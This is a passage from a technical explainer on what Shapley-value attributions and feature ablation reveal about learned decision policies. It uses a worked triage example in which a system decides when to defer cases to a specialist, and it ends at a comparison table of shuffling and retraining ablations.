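# What Shapley-value and feature-ablation attributions can and cannot show about learned decision policies

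## Learned decision policies and the inputs they use

Shapley-value attribution and feature ablation are two ways to measure how much each input matters to a trained model. Attribution divides a number the model produces among its inputs. Ablation removes an input and measures how much worse the model performs. Analysts often use both on models that predict something, such as tomorrow's electricity price or a patient's risk of sepsis, and also use them on models that choose actions. "Matters" is harder to define for models that choose actions, because an input can change an estimate without changing the action based on it.

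### Predicting and acting

A feature is one piece of information a model receives about a case, such as a patient's age or the hour of the day. A trained model is a rule that turns features into an output, and training sets the numbers in that rule to fit past data. When the output is an action or a set of probabilities over actions, the rule is a learned decision policy.

Many such policies come from reinforcement learning, where a program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviews more than 250 papers on explaining these systems and sets out the standard vocabulary. The state is the situation at a given moment and consists of feature values. The return is the total reward from then on. A value function estimates a policy's expected return from a state, and an action-value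 function estimates the expected return if a particular action is taken first. The difference between two action values in a state is how much better one action is estimated to be than the other.

Other policies estimate a risk and act if it passes a threshold. Whether that works depends on how much people already know about the action. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses umbrellas as an easy case, because everyone knows that they keep off the rain and so needs only a forecast. Housing support is a harder case. Many jurisdictions rank homeless people with the VI-SPDAT, a tool that scores how likely a person is to return to homelessness within two years without extra help. This ranking puts the people at highest risk first, and they may not be the people expected to benefit most from help. Raji and colleagues accept that ranking by risk can be reasonable,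 since serving the worst-off first is a defensible value and risk without help is easier to estimate than the effect of help. They object that organizations often choose between ranking by risk and ranking by expected benefit by default, when they adopt an existing tool.

A change in a prediction can also fail to produce a proportionate change in the action, because actions change in jumps. For example, the operator of a large battery forecasts electricity prices and then picks a charging schedule. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, point out that a large change in the forecast may leave the schedule unchanged, while a small change near a boundary between schedules can change it. An accurate explanation of the forecast may therefore not explain the schedule well.

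### Two kinds of deferral

Researchers use "defer" to mean either postponing a decision or handing it to someone else. In both senses, the quantity of interest is the value of deferral, which is the expected gain from deferring compared with deciding now.

Postponing a decision is useful when better information is coming. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies a stock-ordering problem with reviews on Monday and Thursday. The cheap supplier stops taking orders before the demand forecast improves. A dearer supplier stays open and charges the same price on both days, so nothing is lost by waiting to order from it. The paper's test compares two quantities. The information gain is how much the new information improves the later choice. The delay cost is an upper limit on what the decision-maker loses by carrying out the same choice later. If the gain is at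 least as large as that limit, the decision-maker need only settle the options that are about to expire and can leave the rest open. Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge on late orders from the dearer supplier. Once it passed about 0.54 per unit, their exact calculation showed that ordering early was the best plan in some situations.

The other kind of deferral hands the case to a person or to a stronger model. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes a model that either predicts or outputs "PASS", in which case an outside decision-maker takes over. The model is trained to improve the result of the whole system, including the outside decision-maker, which the paper calls learning to defer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain that the best rule defers where the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking,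 rather than wherever the model is most uncertain. Deferring doesn't help with a case that is just as hard for the expert.

Deferral models rely heavily on uncertainty, which is still the natural thing to measure. In *L2D-Clinical* (2026), a simple weighted formula determines which clinical texts a small language model passes to a large one. On two tasks, the largest weights (+0.82 and +0.91) are on the entropy of the small model's prediction, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities. The model's confidence and the gap between its top two answers both have negative weights. These three features overlap a good deal because they all summarize the same probabilities, so the weights are weak evidence that entropy in particular drives deferral.

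The other side of the comparison is the expert, whose time is limited. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, model a language model that answers a stream of queries and can send any of them to a pool of experts with a queue. They assume that the experts are always right. For each query they compare two action values, stated as costs:

cost of deferring − cost of accepting = marginal cost of deferral − expected cost of a wrong answer

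The marginal cost of deferral includes the price of the expert's review and the extra future cost of a longer queue. The best policy defers when the expected cost of a wrong answer exceeds this marginal cost. It can therefore defer an answer on a quiet day and accept one with the same confidence on a busy day. The system learns whether an answer was correct only for the queries it deferred, so its records have no correctness labels for accepted answers, which makes them harder to study later.

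Some problems involve both kinds at once. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (2021) studies treatment in which the system estimates at every step whether calling the expert now is better than waiting until the next step. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers a software agent that lacks a piece of information and can either search for it again or interrupt a busy person. Once the agent has done all the work it can without that information, two thresholds on the number of failed searches determine its best policy. Waiting in these settings risks more than lost time. Lin and colleagues note that an agent that carries on may learn whether it needs help, but may also take an irreversible step.

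### Attribution and ablation

An attribution is a number that represents a feature's share of some quantity the model produces. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payout among players who contributed unequally. *Which Site, and When* (2026), a study of glacial lake bursts, landslides and ice floods in the Himalaya, applies them in the usual way, with the features as the players and a single prediction as the payout. A feature's share is its average contribution over every order in which the features could join.

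Ablation removes a feature, or a whole feature category, and measures the resulting loss of skill. In the Himalayan study, the researchers check their attributions by deleting the top-ranked features, retraining the model and looking for a fall in skill. "Attribution alone proves nothing," they write, reasonably, because a feature can be credited with predictions that a correlated feature would have supported just as well. But retraining produces a different model, which may use a substitute for something the original relied on completely. The researchers therefore go too far when they conclude from unchanged skill that the original model was not really relying on the deleted features.

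The two methods can disagree on ordinary data. *ModelLens* (2026), which presents a system for picking the best AI model for a task, applied both to the system's inputs. A candidate model's name and its written description each helped a lot alone but added much less when the other was present. Shapley-style averaging showed this overlap, which removing one input at a time had obscured.

Either method can be applied to one decision or many. In the usual terms, as Saulières reports them, a local explanation concerns the choice of one action in one state, and a global explanation concerns the whole policy. An explanation of a sequence of actions falls between the two. Analysts often build a global summary by averaging local attributions, which can hide a feature's influence. For example, if a feature pushes half the cases towards deferral and the other half equally hard away from it, its average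 push is zero.

### A running example

Suppose an automated model answers incoming cases, and a triage system decides whether to keep each answer or send the case to a specialist. The triage system receives three inputs, each coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. A is yes when the model's confidence is low. B is yes when a second model gives a different answer. C is yes when a specialist is free.

Each input is yes half the time. A and B agree in 90% of cases: both are yes in 45% and both are no in 45%, which leaves 5% where only A is yes and 5% where only B is. C is independent of both. The system has learned this value of deferral:

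g = 4A + 2C − 1.5

It defers when g is above zero. In the example, g equals the true expected gain from deferring, given the three inputs, so there is no estimation error. Every case includes B, but the formula doesn't use it.

| A (model unsure) | C (specialist free) | g | Action | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −1.5 | decide now | 25% |
| no | yes | 0.5 | defer | 25% |
| yes | no | 2.5 | defer | 25% |
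| yes | yes | 4.5 | defer | 25% |

The average of g is 1.5, so the system would gain 1.5 per case by deferring every case. If it defers only when g is positive, which is three cases out of four, it gains 1.875 per case, averaged over all cases.

Input C shows the difference between an estimate and an action. An available specialist always adds 2 to g. When the model's confidence is low, g rises from 2.5 to 4.5 and the system defers either way, but when confidence is high, g rises from −1.5 to 0.5 and the decision reverses.

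### Three questions about importance

Whether B matters in this system depends on which of three questions someone is asking, and people who read importance scores tend to confuse them.

One is about what the model computes, and here B does not matter. Switching B from yes to no while holding A and C fixed never changes g. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call such a feature functionally null. The formula alone establishes this, without data on how often the inputs occur.

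Another question is what information the data contain, and here B looks important. When B is yes, A is also yes 90% of the time, so someone who knows only B should expect a gain of 4 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 − 1.5 = 3.1. When B is no, the expected gain is −0.1. B alone would therefore be a decent guide to when to defer, but for someone who already knows A and C, learning B does not change the expected gain. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish marginal relevance (the feature by itself) from conditional relevance (the feature on top of all the others), and a feature can have either without the other. They also give an example of conditional relevance without marginal relevance, in which two fair coins are tossed and the outcome is yes when exactly one lands heads. Knowing how one coin landed does not help predict the outcome, but knowing how both landed determines it.

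In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) framed the choice between these two questions for Shapley values. They argued that neither is the right choice in general, and a different one worked better in each of their two applications, credit risk and biological discovery. That seems sensible, because a rejected loan applicant wants to know what the lender's formula did, while a biologist wants to know which genes carry information about a disease, whether or not a particular model used them.

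The example as defined does not determine what would happen if someone changed the setup, because it only specifies that g equals the true expected gain for cases as they now arrive. Suppose an engineer adjusts the first model so that it never reports being unsure. A becomes no everywhere, g drops by 4 in half the cases, and the system stops deferring whenever no specialist is free. The model makes just as many mistakes as before, so the true gain from deferring has not dropped, and g is now wrong. Or suppose someone replaces the second model with one that never disagrees. The triage decisions stay the same. But if the specialists had been reading the second model's objections, their work might get worse, and B would then matter in a way that the formula does not include.

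The documentation of SHAP, the most familiar software for applying Shapley values to models, includes *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues. The article cautions against assuming that such tools also identify what a decision-maker should change to alter an outcome. *FADO* (2026) instead trains a model to estimate the effect of intervening on each feature in tabular data, and its rankings differ in kind from those of predictive attribution methods.

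Randomization closes part of the gap. Raskutti and colleagues show that if chance alone sets a feature's value, the feature is unrelated to the outcome in the data if and only if intervening on it would have no effect. Input C's independence from A and B does not establish that chance alone sets its value. For example, specialists might be free mostly at night, and night cases might differ in ways that none of the three inputs records. To learn what hiring more specialists would do, the operator would have to vary their availability at random or argue from outside knowledge that their availability is unrelated to such unrecorded differences.

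## How Shapley values divide a model's output among its inputs

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values in 1953 for games in which any subset of the players, called a coalition, could earn some amount without the rest. When the players are a model's features, a coalition is a subset of features whose values are treated as known, while the rest are treated as unknown. A payoff function v gives each coalition a number, usually the model's expected output when only those features are known.

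### The formula and its weights

For feature i in a model with d features, the Shapley value is

φ(i) = the sum, over every coalition S that lacks i, of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and ! denotes a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The right-hand bracket is what feature i adds when it joins S. The left-hand bracket is a weight. If the features are revealed one at a time in random order, the weight is the probability that the features revealed before i are exactly those in S. There are d! possible orders, and |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! of them meet this condition, because the members of S can appear in any order among themselves, and so can the features that follow i. The Shapley value is therefore the average of what i adds over all orders.

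The three inputs of the triage example can be ordered in six ways. A comes first in two of them, so what A adds to the empty coalition has a weight of 1/3. A follows B alone in one order (B, A, C) and C alone in another (C, A, B), so each of those additions has a weight of 1/6. A comes last in the remaining two orders, so what it adds to B and C together has a weight of 1/3.

The averaging matters when features interact. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, with 0 replacing any unknown input. The first input revealed adds nothing, because the product is still 0, and the second adds 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 1/2.

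### Four axioms and a theorem

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the payoff of the full coalition minus the payoff of the empty one. For a model, this difference is usually the prediction minus the average prediction. In a triage case where g is 4.5 and its average is 1.5, the shares must total 3.

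Symmetry requires that two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every coalition. If a model uses two identical columns in the same way, they get equal credit regardless of their names or positions in the file.

Under the null player axiom, a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero. Under additivity, a feature's share of a sum of payoffs equals the sum of its shares of each payoff. If a model's output is the sum of 500 decision trees' outputs, an analyst can divide each tree's output separately and add up each feature's shares.

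The proof of uniqueness starts with a payoff function that assigns 1 to any coalition containing all of a group of features T and 0 to any other. Features outside T are null players and get 0. Features inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them an equal share of the 1. Sarpong and Commey's product of two inputs is a payoff function of this kind. Every payoff function that assigns 0 to the empty coalition is a unique weighted sum of such functions, so additivity (which here also covers multiplying by a constant) determines all the shares.

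SHAP dates from 2017, when Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* applied this result to all explanation methods that express a prediction as a constant plus one number per feature. The paper showed that six existing methods take this form. Within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three properties, which follows largely from a theorem that Young proved in 1985. First, the constant and the feature numbers must add up to the prediction. Second, a feature missing from the input must get zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, that feature's share must not fall, a property called consistency. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already used Shapley values to explain individual predictions, but Lundberg and Lee connected them to other explanation methods and found faster ways to estimate them.

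### Choosing the payoff function

The theorem shows that there is only one acceptable way to divide a fixed payoff function v, but it doesn't specify what v should be. A trained model doesn't come with a payoff for each coalition, because it normally needs a value for every input before it can produce an output. Someone therefore has to define the model's output when an input is unknown.

Sarpong and Commey's product shows how much the shares depend on this decision. Suppose the first input counts as 1 when unknown, while the second still counts as 0. Revealing the first input then changes nothing, and revealing the second raises the product from 0 to 1, so the shares are 0 and 1 instead of 1/2 and 1/2. The model and its prediction are the same, and both divisions satisfy all four axioms, but each explains the prediction relative to a different starting point.

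The removal rule in the payoff function fills in unknown features. Marginal removal draws their values from their overall distribution, while conditional removal draws them from their distribution given the known features. Researchers disagree about which is better when features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal, then proposed assuming that features are independent to make the calculation practical. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, report that marginal removal has since become dominant, including in the most common open-source packages.

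The axioms can't settle that dispute, so citing them doesn't justify a paper's choice of removal rule. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that every version satisfies the axioms for its own payoff function, and that people often confuse axioms about the payoff function with axioms about the model. Under marginal removal, an input that the model's formula ignores is a null player and gets zero attribution. Under conditional removal, the same input may change a coalition's payoff because it carries information about inputs that the formula does use.

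### The calculation, step by step

In the triage case where the model has low confidence, the second model gives a different answer and a specialist is free, A, B and C are all 1 and g is 4.5. The calculation under marginal removal has four steps.

The analyst chooses background data, a set of rows that supplies values for unknown features. Here the background is the whole population of cases. For each coalition, the analyst builds artificial rows, each combining the case's values for the known features with a background row's values for the unknown ones. If only A is known, every artificial row has A = 1, while B and C vary as they do in the background. The coalition's payoff is the model's average output on these rows. With only A known, the model outputs 4.5 for the half of the rows where C = 1 and 2.5 for the other half, so the payoff is 3.5.

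| Known inputs | Average of g |
|---|---|
| none | 1.5 |
| A | 3.5 |
| B | 1.5 |
| C | 2.5 |
| A and B | 3.5 |
| A and C | 4.5 |
| B and C | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | 4.5 |

Finally, the analyst averages each input's contribution over the six orders. A adds 2 to every coalition it joins, B adds 0 and C adds 1, so these amounts are their shares. The shares total 3, the difference between 4.5 and the average of 1.5.

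The order makes no difference here because g is a weighted sum. For such models, Lundberg and Lee calculate a feature's share directly, as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. A's share is 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, and C's is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.

### What the background data change

Shapley values compare a case with the background, so a different background gives different values. Suppose the analyst uses only cases from busy hours, when no specialist is free. C is then 0 in every background row, the average of g falls to 0.5, and C's share at A = B = C = 1 rises from 1 to 2. The shares now explain why g is higher in this case than in a typical busy-hour case, rather than a typical case overall. The operator may want either explanation.

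Using a single reference value instead of a set of rows is simpler but can mislead. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model with a person's gender as one input, coded 0 or 1, where 0 also stands for "unknown". A man's gender gets a share of 0 if men are coded 0 and −10 if they are coded 1, although the two versions make identical predictions.

The number of rows matters too. For tree models, SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1000 random rows. If given a larger table, SHAP's standard routine for tabular data keeps 100 random rows by default. According to SHAP's *Release notes*, the software began logging a message about this only in version 0.52.0, in May 2026. In the triage example, the average of A over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.05, so A's share of 2 has a standard error of 0.2. With 1000 rows, the share's standard error would be about 0.06. That is precise enough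 to rank A above C, but not to rank two features whose shares differ by a tenth.

Some researchers now check this for their own data. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), a study of slag-based binders, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows over ten random splits of the data and found negligible differences between the two largest. *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), which models the background signal in a telescope camera, used 250 rows because larger samples did not make the results more reliable.

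Adding more rows cannot correct a background drawn from the wrong population. *RelShap* (2026) treats the choice between the training data and the full data as unimportant if their distributions match, but warns that a heavily skewed or deliberately manipulated background can distort the shares substantially. The choice of background can also matter without any manipulation. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) explained one case from each of four time-series datasets ten times, changing only the background, and KernelSHAP's results varied more than those of the five other methods. The test covered only four cases, and one of the other methods was the paper's own.

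### Why exact calculation is slow

Each feature is either known or unknown, so every added feature doubles the number of coalitions. Three features have 8 coalitions, and twenty have 1,048,576. With 100 background rows, an exact calculation for twenty features would run the model about 105 million times to explain one case. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at around twenty features. By default, the R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features and uses a method that relies partly on sampling for more.

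The simplest way to save time is to sample the orders. The analyst draws a random order, reveals the features one by one, records what each adds, and repeats. The average of a feature's recorded contributions is correct in expectation, but halving its error takes four times as many orders. Going through a whole order saves work because the payoff after one feature joins is the starting point for the next. It also ensures that the estimated shares add up to the right total.

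KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces this averaging with a regression. It evaluates a sample of coalitions and then looks for one number per feature such that a coalition's payoff is as close as possible to a constant plus the numbers of its known features. A coalition of k features counts in the fit with the weight

(d − 1) / [ (number of coalitions of size k) × k × (d − k) ]

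With ten features, a coalition of one has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression over all coalitions with these weights returns the Shapley values, so the only error comes from sampling coalitions. KernelSHAP uses only the model's outputs, so it works on any model.

According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP's default number of evaluations is 2048 plus twice the number of features. That is enough for every coalition of eleven features, about half the coalitions of twelve, and 0.2% of the coalitions of twenty. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, the software also selects ten features by default and fits only those. In a model with 40 inputs, a share of zero may therefore mean only that the input was not among the ten selected, and a reader could easily mistake that input for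 a null player.

The best sampling method depends on the dataset. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on tree models for which they could calculate exact Shapley values. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement (the features it left out) converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that took more samples for the features with the most variable contributions did better, probably because many of those features contributed almost nothing and needed few samples.

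### TreeSHAP and its two modes

Many models for tabular data are ensembles of decision trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for these models without sampling coalitions. A decision tree tests features one after another until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether a case reaches it. If a path tests six features, only 64 distinct coalitions matter for its leaf, even if the model has hundreds of inputs. TreeSHAP combines the calculations for all the leaves in one pass through the tree and, by additivity, sums the results over the trees. Its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature.

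It has two modes, which use different payoff functions. The interventional mode applies marginal removal with a background dataset, and its results are exact for that dataset. The path-dependent mode needs no background dataset. According to *QuadraSHAP* (2026), this mode follows the case's own branch where the tree splits on a known feature. Where the tree splits on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the proportion of training cases that went each way.

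Path-dependent results depend on how the tree is built as well as on what it computes. Suppose one tree computes g by splitting on A and then C, and another splits on B first, then A, then C. Both give the same output for every case. In the second tree, knowing only that B is 1 restricts the average to cases on that branch, so the payoff is the 3.1 already calculated for such cases instead of the overall 1.5, and B gets some of the credit. B gets none in the first tree because it never appears there. The interventional mode gives B zero in both trees because, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) notes, its results depend only on the relation between the model's inputs and outputs.

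In *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this inconsistency but say that the path-dependent mode is the most widely used for tree ensembles because it is fast. That seems to conflict with Whitehouse and colleagues' view that marginal removal dominates. Software defaults help explain both impressions. Since version 0.47, SHAP has used the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The shapiq library defaults to the path-dependent mode, as does the built-in function in XGBoost, a popular program for training tree ensembles. A published chart labelled only "SHAP values" could have come from either mode, so authors need to report which one they used.

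Both modes have become faster. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) describes algorithms for the interventional mode whose computation grows with the number of explained cases plus the number of background rows, rather than with their product. For the path-dependent mode, Wettenstein and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value by giving each feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in random order. When a feature arrives at time p, each of the others is already present with probability p. The feature's Shapley value is its average contribution at a given p, averaged over all values of p. For a tree, this average contribution is a simple polynomial in p, and evaluating it at eight fixed values of p was enough to reach the limit of the computer's precision. On 12 benchmark models, the method ran between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the original TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor.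 XGBoost (2026) adopted it in version 3.3.0, released in July.

The units of the shares can also mislead. For an XGBoost model that predicts yes or no, SHAP by default divides the log-odds among the inputs. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of yes to the probability of no. A share of 2 in log-odds can raise the probability of yes from 50% to 88%, or from 88% to 98%. SHAP can divide the probability instead, but only in the interventional mode.

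### From single cases to a global ranking

Each of these values applies to one case. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute values of the shares across cases, as SHAP's bar plot does by default. In the triage example, A's share is 2 when the model's confidence is low and −2 when it is high, C's share is 1 or −1, and B's is always 0. The global scores are 2 for A, 1 for C and 0 for B. Averaging the signed shares would have given 0 for all three.

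Dropping the signs hides the direction of the effect. If the formula contained −4A instead of 4A, low confidence would discourage deferral rather than encourage it, but A would still score 2. A plot of the individual shares, with one dot per case, keeps this information.

The ranking also does not show interactions. For example, two models could each take a pair of fair coins as input, with heads coded as 1. One model outputs half the number of heads, so each coin has a separate effect. The other follows the earlier coin example and outputs 1 only when exactly one coin lands heads, so the coins matter only together. Yet under marginal removal every share in both models is either 0.25 or −0.25, so each coin gets a global score of 0.25 in both. SHAP can calculate interaction values, which split each share into a feature's main effect and its joint effects with other features. These values differ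 between the two models, because the first has only main effects and the second only joint ones.

A feature that rarely applies but is decisive when it does can also rank low. Suppose the triage system had a fourth input, unrelated to the others, that marks cases the law forbids it to defer. The input is yes in 1% of cases, where it subtracts 10 from g and always rules out deferral. Its share is −9.9 in those cases and 0.1 in the rest, for a global score of about 0.2, a fifth of C's. SHAP's *beeswarm plot* guide notes that the usual score favours broad average effects over rare large ones, and offers sorting by the largest absolute share as an alternative. That would put the legal restriction first, but it would also let a single odd case determine a feature's rank, so it makes sense to look at both orderings.

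Global scores usually come without error bars. Whitehouse and colleagues report that no method existed for putting confidence intervals on them before their work, even though analysts routinely use the scores to select features. This is difficult partly because the absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, where standard statistical theory doesn't apply. They replace the absolute value with a smooth curve and correct for the bias that comes from estimating the underlying relation. Their intervals describe how features contribute to the true average outcome, not how one trained model uses them. In either case, errors in the individual shares are a problem. A feature whose true share is always zero can get a positive score from noise alone, because taking absolute values keeps positive and negative errors from canceling.

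Using the ranking to choose which features to keep also assumes that the highest-scoring features make the best set. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, who showed that the Shapley axioms do not guarantee this. For example, if a model relies equally on two copies of a measurement, both get the same score and may rank near the top, although a retrained model could do just as well with one of them.

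## How ablation measures what a feature or category contributes

Ablation can show whether a model could do without an input that SHAP ranks highly, such as one of two copies of the same measurement. The analyst has to choose how to remove the input and how to measure performance, and both choices can change which inputs look important.

The triage system's performance can be measured by squared error or by policy gain. Squared error is the average squared difference between g and the actual gain from deferral. Actual gains vary around g because of factors the inputs don't record, so even the full system has some squared error. The squared-error figures below are increases over that amount. Policy gain is the average gain per case from following the system's decisions, and it is 1.875 for the full system.

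### Removing an input from a trained model

Constant fill, the procedure that takes the least computation, sets the input to the same value in every case and leaves the model unchanged. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses each feature's average as the constant and records the change in the model's output. This measures how much a trained model depends on the input's departures from the constant, so the result depends on which constant the analyst picks. In the triage system, fixing A at its average of 0.5 raises the squared error by 4, while fixing it at 0 or 1 raises it by 8. With A fixed at 0, the system defers only when a specialist is free, and the policy gain falls by 0.625. With A fixed at 1, it defers every case, and the gain falls by 0.375.

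The constant that replaces deleted features can determine whether an importance ranking looks better than chance. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) studies a model that identifies crops from the spectral bands of satellite images. The researchers deleted bands from most to least important and measured the area under the resulting curve, where a smaller area means a faster decline. A ranking from GradientSHAP, a faster approximation of Shapley values, did slightly worse than a random order when zeros replaced the deleted bands (0.260 against 0.245), but better when averages replaced them (0.299 against 0.343).

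Shuffling avoids having to choose a constant. In this method, usually called permutation importance, the analyst reorders one column at random, so that each case receives some other case's value, and measures how much the error rises. It is the counterpart of marginal removal. In the triage system, shuffling A gives half the cases the wrong value, which moves g by 4 in each of those cases, so the squared error rises by 16 × 0.5 = 8. Shuffling C raises it by 2, and shuffling B has no effect.

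Shuffling a feature measures how much one trained model relies on it, even if the feature is unrelated to the outcome. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that subtracts one feature from an exact copy of it, when neither is related to the outcome. The model always outputs zero. When one of the two features is shuffled, they no longer cancel, and the squared error rises from 1 to 3. The feature looks important only because the shuffled data contain combinations that never occur in reality.

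Correlated inputs cause a milder form of the same problem. A and B disagree in 10% of triage cases, but shuffling A makes them disagree in half. The triage formula doesn't use B, so the new combinations do no extra harm, but a more flexible model may behave erratically on combinations that were rare or absent in training. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) describes two main ways to avoid this: redrawing the feature from its distribution given the other features, or training a new model.

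Conditional shuffling redraws a feature's values based on the other inputs. It keeps the trained model and removes only the information that the other inputs don't carry. In the triage system, a value of A redrawn based on B differs from the real one in 18% of cases, so the squared error rises by 16 × 0.18 = 2.88 instead of 8. But the analyst has to estimate how each feature depends on all the others, which can be as hard as the original prediction problem.

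A score of zero is also ambiguous under any kind of shuffling. Ewald and colleagues point out that a model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average outcome, so it can ignore a feature that affects only how widely outcomes vary. Shuffling that feature then gives a score of zero, even though someone worried about rare, large losses would want the information the feature carries.

### Training a new model without the input

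In a retraining ablation, the analyst deletes the column, trains a new model on the remaining columns and compares the two models on the same test cases. Statisticians call the single-feature version leave-one-covariate-out. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines it as

importance of feature j = average over test cases of [ loss of the model trained without j − loss of the full model ]

where the loss is any measure of error, such as squared error. This estimates what would happen if the input became unavailable and the developers had time to adapt. It is also the closest of these procedures to conditional relevance, because the new model can use everything else. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants to know whether measuring a biomarker is strictly necessary for the best predictions.

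The triage system retrained without A (low confidence) computes 3.2B + 2C − 1.1, using B (the second model's disagreement) as an imperfect substitute for A. Given B, the probability that A is yes is either 0.9 or 0.1, so A's remaining variance is 0.09. Multiplying this by the square of A's coefficient gives an increase in squared error of 16 × 0.09 = 1.44. C has no substitute, and removing it raises the error by 4 × 0.25 = 1. Removing B doesn't change the error, because the original formula ignored it.

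Retraining also avoids unrealistic combinations of feature values. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) notes that the new model never receives a value for the missing feature, so no one has to invent one. Retraining requires a full training run per feature, which is manageable for the ten or so features typical of that field but takes a lot of compute for a large neural network.

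On real data, shuffling and retraining can produce noticeably different rankings. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features over 731 days. Both procedures ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the data among the top six features, but in different orders. Both orders are valid because shuffling measures how much the trained forest relies on a feature, while retraining measures how much worse a new forest predicts without it.

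### Removing a category, or keeping only one

Removing inputs one at a time understates information that they share. In the triage system, retraining without A raises the squared error by 1.44, and retraining without B leaves it unchanged. Both inputs describe doubt about the model's answer, so they form a natural feature category. Retraining without the whole category raises the error by 4, nearly three times the sum of the separate increases.

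*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) found something similar in a system that ranks candidate answers to questions. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, removing any single feature had little effect, but removing two together lowered performance by significantly more than the sum of the two separate drops. Overlapping features produce this pattern because the system can rely on either one until both are gone, although the paper calls it complementarity. Features that work only in combination show the opposite pattern. In the example of two coins where the outcome is yes when exactly one lands heads, removing either coin destroys the prediction, so removing both does no further damage.

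A category's contribution can be measured by retraining the model without it, which shows what it adds to all the other features, or by training on it alone and comparing the result with a model that always predicts the average. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, call these procedures leave-one-group-out and leave-one-group-in. They suggest the second when each source of data is expensive, such as when deciding whether a diagnosis needs brain imaging.

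One simulation shows why an analyst should test each feature group both by removing it and by using it alone. The data has three groups of ten features, and the second group is a near-copy of the first. Removing either of the first two groups and retraining changed the error by about 0, but using either one alone reduced it by 3.93. Removing the third group raised the error by 1.01. An analyst who saw only the leave-one-group-out results might discard both of the first two groups and lose the strongest signal in the data. Shuffling either of those groups in the full model raised the error by about 2.6, because that model had learned to use both.

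Au and colleagues also added groups one at a time, choosing the one that helped most at each step. Over 100 random splits of the data, one near-copy came first 46 times and the other 54 times. The third group always came second, and the remaining near-copy was added in only 15 splits. This is more useful to a buyer of data than any single score, because it shows that one of the two copies is enough and that it hardly matters which. Shapley values for whole categories instead average a category's contribution over every set of other categories it could join.

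An analyst who shuffles a category should move its columns together, so that each case receives all its values for that category from one other case. Shuffling the columns separately would also break the relations among them, and the result would include the effect of that break.

### Error and decisions can rank inputs differently

Retraining changes a model's decisions as well as its estimates. When retrained without A, the triage system defers unless B and C are both no. Without C, it defers only when A is yes. Without A and B, its estimate is always positive and it defers every case. The table compares the losses from retraining with those from shuffling the same inputs in the original system.

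| Inputs removed | Rise in squared error, shuffling | Loss of policy gain, shuffling | Rise in squared error, retraining | Loss of policy gain, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.500 | 1.44 | 0.100 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.125 |
| A and B | 8 | 0.500 | 4 | 0.375 |

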